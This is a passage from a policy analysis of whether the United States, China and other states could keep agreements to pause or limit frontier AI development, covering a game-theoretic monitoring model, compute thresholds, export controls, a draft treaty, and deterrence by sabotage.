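Gan builds these payoffs from assumptions about what a government values. Surviving is worth 1 and controlling the technology's strategic benefits is worth another 4. The two countries share that control equally if both pause or both race, but a successful cheater takes all of it. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are then:

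- joint pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- successful secret advance: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- waiting while the rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

If inspectors discover a secret advance in time, the other country resumes its own programme, since racing gives it 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. The cheater then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If q is the chance of being caught in time, cheating yields 3.2 − 2.2q on average. A government keeps the agreement if cheating yields no more than 2.5, so q must be at least 32 per cent.

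The amount of monitoring needed depends on the response window. Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of times a month that inspectors would find a breach. If the window is w months, the chance of catching a cheater in time is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32 per cent, mw must be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, that requires 0.032 findings a month, or about one every 31 months.

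For an agreement to hold, the monitoring needed to deter cheating must also cost each country no more than that country gains from cooperating. Each gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, and Gan assumes that enough monitoring for one finding a month would cost each of them 27. Neither will therefore pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month. With these numbers, the window must be at least 6.9 months for an agreement to hold.

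### How new chips shorten the response window

The agreement passes this test at the start, because the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, which is twice its original lag. Catching up takes longer than the original lag because the follower gets much of its knowledge from the leader and has less left to learn as the gap narrows. In Gan's calibration, this learning supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress and closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. As it shrinks, the follower has to rely on its own slower research.

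Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. The follower's own research would therefore start twice as fast if it began cheating after one year, and four times as fast after two. It wouldn't learn from the leader any faster, so waiting two years would cut the time it needs to catch up by about half rather than three-quarters.

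| Months into the pause | Response window, months | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both governments would rather race than provide enough monitoring. Their preference changes at month 18.9. The leader is still exactly as far ahead as on the first day, so a government that watched only the gap between the two countries' systems would miss the growing danger.

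If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would be supportable until month 31.8. The agreement wouldn't break down then, because too little of the example's 36-month pause would remain for a cheater to catch up before both countries restart. If monitoring cost twice as much, the two countries could never agree to pause. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme after a warning, the pause would be supportable only until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

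Gan compares these figures with Plan A, a proposal by the research group AI Futures Project. Under the plan, the United States and China would pause frontier AI development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. In the basic example, voluntary cooperation would fail less than a third of the way through the pause.

Negotiators could make the limit last longer. Both countries could commit to the same safety research, which would make the pause more valuable and extend the limit to month 25.5 in Gan's example. They could also restrict new data centres, since the window shrinks only because computing power grows. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the limit would end in month 10.9. The companies that build data centres would be harder to persuade, however.

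American chip controls and better protection against theft would also lengthen the time China needs to catch up. In the model, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving how fast the follower learns from the leader raises it to 14.9. A policy that China regards as hostile could therefore make it safer for the United States to pause. But the model doesn't include the resentment such a policy causes, which could make China less willing to sign a joint limit.

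The outlook is worse if the rivals are more evenly matched. A follower that started six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. No pause could then start at Gan's basic monitoring cost, though one could if monitoring cost half as much. If the two countries were also equally capable, any secret advance would put the cheater ahead at once. A pause could then start only if a cheater needed a lead of at least 6.9 months to gain a decisive advantage.

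### When one government doubts the danger

Gan assumes that both governments view the risk the same way. We used the same formulas and kept all the other assumptions to calculate what would happen if one government thought the chance of catastrophe was 10 per cent no matter who advanced.

This government still gets 2.5 from a joint pause. But it now expects 3.7 from a successful secret advance and 1.9 from a race, because it doesn't think racing adds any danger. It gains only 0.6 more from the pause than from the race, and all of that comes from saved development costs. It will therefore accept at most 0.6/27, or 0.022, findings a month.

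It is also much harder to deter. If the chance of being caught in time is q, cheating is worth 3.7 − 1.8q, which is more than the 2.5 from complying unless q is at least two-thirds. Reaching that chance in a 12-month window requires 0.092 findings a month, about four times the rate this government will pay for. So no agreement holds even on the first day, however worried the other government is.

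The worried government could not solve this by paying for all the monitoring. That much monitoring would cost the two countries about 4.9 in total, and their total gain from the pause is only 2.1. Monitoring would have to cost about a quarter of what Gan assumes.

A government also has to believe that racing makes catastrophe more likely. One that thought catastrophe was 50 per cent likely whatever anyone did would still refuse a pause, because deterring it would take 0.043 findings a month and it would accept only 0.022. In Gan's example, one country's advance adds a third as much risk as a race does. If we keep that proportion and leave the risk under a joint pause at 10 per cent, the doubting government would have to put the risk under a race at just over 30 per cent before a pause could begin.

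The Trump administration's public statements are closer to the doubting government's view than to the one Gan assumes. Trump says AI has harmful elements that need careful management, but he and Bessent treat losing the American lead as a danger in itself. If they believe this, better inspection technology alone is unlikely to persuade them. They would also need evidence that competition makes a disaster more likely.

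### How far to trust the model

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the payoffs assumed for survival and control, so month 18.9 is an illustration rather than a forecast.

The dates when cooperation is supportable depend heavily on the assumed risks. In Gan's simulation of AI development, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 36-month joint pause carries 2.3 per cent. At first, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart development and join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and cooperation is supportable from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28 per cent risk, cooperation is supportable for only about three days, because avoiding the race is worth less.

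Even when the agreement passes Gan's test, both countries may race because each expects the other to race, as in the assurance game. The test shows that a pause can last if both governments expect it to, but it doesn't show how they would come to expect that.

The result also depends on what counts as winning. Gan treats a follower as successful once it passes the leader's frozen systems, because it might benefit from even a temporary lead. But if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out the full 36 months, the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, in month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, the follower has nothing decisive to gain by cheating, and the dates in the table no longer apply.

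The leader might also cheat. Gan fixes the follower's time to respond at 12 months, but growing computing power would speed up a secret American programme too. If that response time also shrinks, and 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, the limit falls from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

Governments might demand much better monitoring than the model requires. A 32 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating in theory, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even at the start of the pause, the most monitoring that either country would pay for gives only a 49 per cent chance of catching a violation in time. A president who had to defend the agreement in Congress would probably want better odds.

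The model also assumes that every reported breach is real, but false alarms could restart the race by mistake. It counts the resources needed for monitoring but leaves out Coe and Vaynman's concern that inspectors would learn military secrets. Including these problems would make agreement harder. But the model covers only one round of decisions, and governments that expected to renew the agreement repeatedly would have more reason to keep it.

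It is also uncertain how much a pause would help. In Gan's simulation, a 24-month joint pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 per cent to 7 per cent if the danger ends once the first country finishes developing its AI. If the other country continues and its systems remain dangerous, the pause cuts the chance from 99 per cent to 79 per cent.

### The case for optimism and the case against

Gan concludes that agreements to pause are hard, "but not out of reach". Rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake, and both conditions would hold for a pause between the two leading AI powers. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, similarly argues in CCTV's report that the United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate against nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no country wants AI to take over.

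Some analysts also value the contacts between the two governments. Kevin Rudd, who leads the Asia Society, welcomed the incident channel and told CCTV News he understood it was already running. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that regular contact between officials and crisis mechanisms could make relations more durable.

The same facts also support the case that the two countries would not keep a limit. Having only two main players makes agreement easier, but it also makes each more afraid of the other's lead. According to Coe and Vaynman's history of arms control, rivals have rarely agreed to limit their weapons. And the shared interest Hinton describes, avoiding an AI takeover, produces cooperation only if both governments think that racing makes a takeover more likely. They have no evidence of that danger as clear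 as the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was for Soviet and American leaders.

Amodei's speed limit might be easier to accept than a full pause, but it could be harder to keep. Inspectors can more easily tell whether research has stopped than whether it is going slightly too fast. A weaker limit also reduces the danger less, so governments will pay for less monitoring.

The two governments are more likely to keep a narrower agreement. Neither gains much by helping terrorists to make biological weapons, so a ban on that use of AI would create little temptation to cheat. They could also agree on testing. Abiri proposes that the next talks cover what developers must do before they release a system, and ChinaTechNews.com reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models. But companies might test their models and still release them just as quickly. Such an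 agreement could last because it required little, like many of the treaties that Barrett describes.

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, so China would also have to judge whether the next American president would keep this one's promise. An 18-month pause could fit within one presidential term, but the five years in Plan A could not.

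## Can limits on AI work if some states stay outside?

If the United States and China both limited frontier AI, a third country could still keep developing it. A country outside a climate agreement cancels only part of the members' effort, but a single outsider that built AI able to endanger every country would defeat the purpose of an AI limit. The value of the limit therefore depends on how long that outsider would take and whether the members could slow it down.

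### Which outsiders matter

Only a few countries make the equipment that frontier AI needs. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on these processors. Two or three companies, mainly South Korean, make most of the fast memory that AI chips use, and Japan supplies other machines and materials.

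A supplier that stayed outside could sell chips to anyone still building frontier AI, much as Argentina sold grain to the Soviet Union during the US embargo of 1980. But Argentina could grow the grain by itself, and no country can yet make the best AI chips alone. TSMC needs ASML's machines, which contain American parts. Participating states could therefore stop an outsider's production by withholding one essential input.

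Countries that host large data centres could also gain, because companies that could not train large models at home might pay to do it there. The Gulf states, for example, have cheap energy and plenty of money. They would need imported chips, but chips already installed would keep working for years.

Britain, France, Canada, Israel and South Korea have capable AI laboratories. They could catch up while the leading countries paused, and hire researchers whose work had been stopped there. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. If China paused too, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up.

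### How closely they have followed American controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It needed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of their machines too. The Dutch government had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, under American pressure. In 2023 Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of equipment, and the Netherlands began to require them for some of ASML's older machines. Both governments later widened their lists.

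Neither government fully matched the American rules. Both still let their companies service many machines already in China, for example. The Dutch rules also took effect about eight months after the governments reached their understanding, which gave Chinese buyers time to stock up. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 36 per cent in 2024, partly because other customers were buying less. A US congressional committee found in 2025 that Chinese chipmakers had spent $38 billion in 2024 on equipment from five leading suppliers, three of them American, and that they had bought most of it legally.

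The Gulf states have followed the chip rules more closely than they followed the sanctions on Russia. The United States has required licences for advanced chips sent there since 2023. G42, the UAE's main AI company, removed Chinese equipment from its data centres and sold its Chinese investments, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. In November 2025 Washington allowed G42 and a Saudi company to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. The UAE and Qatar signed an American-led declaration on AI supply chains in January 2026.

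The UAE could trade Russian gold without American help, but it could not get the best AI chips without American permission, which explains most of the difference in its compliance. This also suggests that a joint limit on AI could weaken the Gulf states' compliance, because they comply in order to build large AI projects, and a limit would take away part of that reward.

American policy has wavered too. In January 2026 the United States began to consider sales to China of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip, which it had previously blocked. In November it tightened its controls again. So a Dutch minister who blocks a sale can't be sure that an American company won't make a similar one.

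An agreement that included China would change these suppliers' incentives. At present the Netherlands and Japan lose Chinese customers, and risk Chinese retaliation, to help the United States stay ahead. If the United States and China were both members, there would be no rival superpower to sell to, and a country that refused to join could face pressure from both. This makes Scher and colleagues' expectation that nearly every state would then join more plausible than it would seem from the record of the export controls.

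### The draft agreement of 2025

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. The institute, an American group, thinks developers are not on track to make such AI safe.

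Before an AI system is trained, nobody can reliably predict what it will be able to do, so the draft limits the number of calculations used in training. It measures computing capacity in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. The times in the table are for chips running at half their maximum speed.

| Operations in training | Rule above this level | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | 1 week |
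| 10²³ | No further training of models older than the agreement | 10 weeks |
| 10²⁴ | No training, apart from approved exceptions | 2 years |

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site within 120 days. Inspectors would watch how the owners used the chips. Running existing AI services would remain legal. Members would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

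The draft bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues say such bans are normally a bad idea, but cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Without a research ban, inspectors would have to search for ever smaller groups of chips. To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and place auditors in some organisations. This is more feasible than it sounds because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

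Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders, and would need permission to sell them many ordinary chips. This would deny outsiders the hardware and give them a reason to join, because members could own AI chips under supervision. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could start with sanctions and escalate to cyberattacks, chip seizures and the bombing of data centres. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large groups of chips.

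Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready for this. They suggest starting with declarations, then adding hotlines and advance notice of large training runs, and setting binding limits only later. The alert channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 would fit the second step, but it doesn't commit either country to binding limits.

### Legitimacy, force and hidden sites

The draft starts with a council of two, the United States and China, which could amend the agreement for everyone. Other members could only make recommendations. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects where power over AI lies, and they would let the council grow. A government with no seat might still see this as a scheme to preserve the two leaders' advantage, since both would keep the chips and know-how they already have.

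The objection is stronger for countries that never join. Members promise in the draft not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but a treaty can't remove the rights of a country outside it. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. Some lawyers accept strikes against an imminent attack, but the draft would allow strikes much earlier. If a court found that the treaty authorised aggression, the whole treaty would be void, because the law of treaties doesn't let members drop the offending part and keep the rest.

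Force could also start the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all have nuclear weapons and are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they might stay outside an AI treaty too. The draft calls for force only as a last resort and requires a public statement of what would end it. Stating the conditions in advance may prevent some misunderstandings. But Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as one precedent, and those strikes did not prevent a larger war in 2026. They acknowledge that their precedents show only that governments can take such measures, and that the measures might not work.

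The draft is also weak inside the coalition. An urgent inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of both council members, so China or the United States could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. China and the United States would keep spying on each other, which helps to find large sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

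### How little computing power is enough?

According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier. At the speed assumed in the draft, 10,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ operations in just under four months. Those chips would have cost about $310 million at 2025 prices, about the price of three or four modern fighter jets.

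The next table shows how these figures change if the computing power needed to match such a model falls by two-thirds each year, as it might without a research ban.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s for a four-month run | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10,000 | $310 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3,300 | $100 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,100 | $35 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 370 | $12 million |
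| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 120 | $4 million |

A defector would at first need a site of about the smallest size that intelligence agencies can probably detect. Two years later, it would need only a smaller site, which they might well miss. Dozens of governments could afford the chips even now, but perhaps only a dozen also have the researchers and enough chips already in the country. Money is therefore a weak barrier to defection, so members would have to rely on controlling chips and knowledge.

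The table understates the cost of the first attempt because it leaves out buildings, staff, experiments and failed runs. "Most" models may also exclude the strongest. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, called the news bad for agreements that rely on checking computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, and that the effect on such agreements depends on how much computing power the dangerous abilities need, which nobody knows. Another commenter concluded that Plan A's pause could not last as long as its designers had hoped, because secret projects would be easier than they assumed.

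Anthropic has drawn a similar lesson for domestic law. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations by itself could miss capable models and that the company has recommended 10²⁵ since June. The draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ is stricter than either, but it would also weaken with time. At a threefold annual improvement in efficiency, 10²⁴ operations in late 2026 achieve about as much as 3 × 10²⁴ did a year earlier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues placed near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

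A country can also skip most of the training. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with enough chips can run and modify the model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared benchmark scores and found that on 3 December the best such model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released, so the gap could be longer.

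No agreement could recall model weights that people have already downloaded. The draft would limit further training of these models to 10²³ operations, but 16 H100s, which would not require monitoring, could pass that limit in under 11 weeks. Still, if China joined and stopped its companies from publishing new weights, outsiders would lose their main source of better models. They would start about three months behind and then have to rely on their own research.

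That research needs computing power too, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. A country with as many good researchers as the leader, but a tenth of the computing power, would progress about 35 per cent as fast. If AI systems did the research, the country's research labour would also depend on chips, and it might progress only 10 per cent as fast. Controls on chips could therefore slow a country that wanted to move past the frontier, even if they could not stop it from copying last year's models.

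Other measures would help to check whether members comply. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing work so that auditors can see how much goes into making AI more capable. In their example, a slowdown reduces that share from 66 to 20 per cent, and they think strict auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discusses limits based on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Such a limit would account for efficiency improvements that a limit on computing power misses, but not for abilities gained in later training. Neither method provides information about an outsider that does not share its records.

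### When should the limits end?

Members will be more willing to accept a limit if they know how it could end. In July 2026, Finke proposed a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society, and the members would then have to agree to them. If they could not agree, they could extend the limits by two years or end them.

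Finke's first priority is that the conditions reflect the real danger. Preserving each state's freedom to decide comes second, ahead of making the conditions easy to check. A fixed date is easy to check but doesn't show whether AI has become safe. An absence of accidents is also weak evidence of safety, because the limits may have prevented them. A council of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might not accept its verdict.

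Finke's plan gives an impatient member some leverage. If extending the limits requires everyone's consent, a government that wants to resume development can block the extension by refusing. Finke suggests that the consent of some members could be enough, though a major power might not sign on those terms.

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal so that members can respond to a country outside the agreement. He imagines such a country obtaining enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice on the day construction began would be free to train larger models by the time the outsider was ready.

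But a member that discovered the site two months late would be bound for two months after the site opened. The same clause lets a member resume development after only four months, whereas Scher and colleagues' draft would make it wait 12 months and surrender chips. A long notice period reassures members about one another but leaves them more exposed to outsiders. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

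### An agreement led by middle powers

Countries without a leading AI industry could also act first. Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour and colleagues proposed this in *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). These countries would form a coalition, agree not to develop superintelligence, and restrict trade with countries that pursued it. As the coalition grew, the United States and China would have more reason to join.

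The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would give such a coalition unusual power because together they can stop production of the best chips. If the world's computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, chips installed today would make up only a quarter of the total in a year. An embargo could therefore hold back the leaders quickly, even if they kept the chips they already own.

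These countries are also unusually exposed to pressure. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence, and all four trade heavily with China. The United States and China would both have an incentive to threaten whichever supplier seemed most likely to give in. China makes some AI chips of its own, so an embargo might hurt the United States more and leave China closer to the lead. Middle powers could more safely use their position to support limits that the United States and China had already accepted.

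### Threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could restrain one another without an agreement to stop. A government that saw a rival close to dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project, first with spies and cyberattacks and if necessary by striking its data centres. Each government would expect this and hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

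Such a threat does not depend on states signing anything, so it applies to outsiders too. It is also partly realistic, since governments already spy on and sabotage one another's weapons programmes. But a government has to detect the project in time. AI progress is harder to recognise than a nuclear attack because it is gradual, and it comes partly from ideas, which bombing cannot destroy. If useful training runs fit into ever smaller sites, a rival will have more trouble finding them.

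Sabotage may only delay a determined state. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. The threat of sabotage is also least credible between two nuclear powers, where it matters most, because each could retaliate.

Scher and colleagues' draft also relies on the threat of force, but it lets a country under attack end the attack by surrendering its chips or accepting enough safeguards. Without an agreement, the country has no settled way to prove that it has stopped the activity that provoked the attack, and may do better to hide its data centres than to close them.
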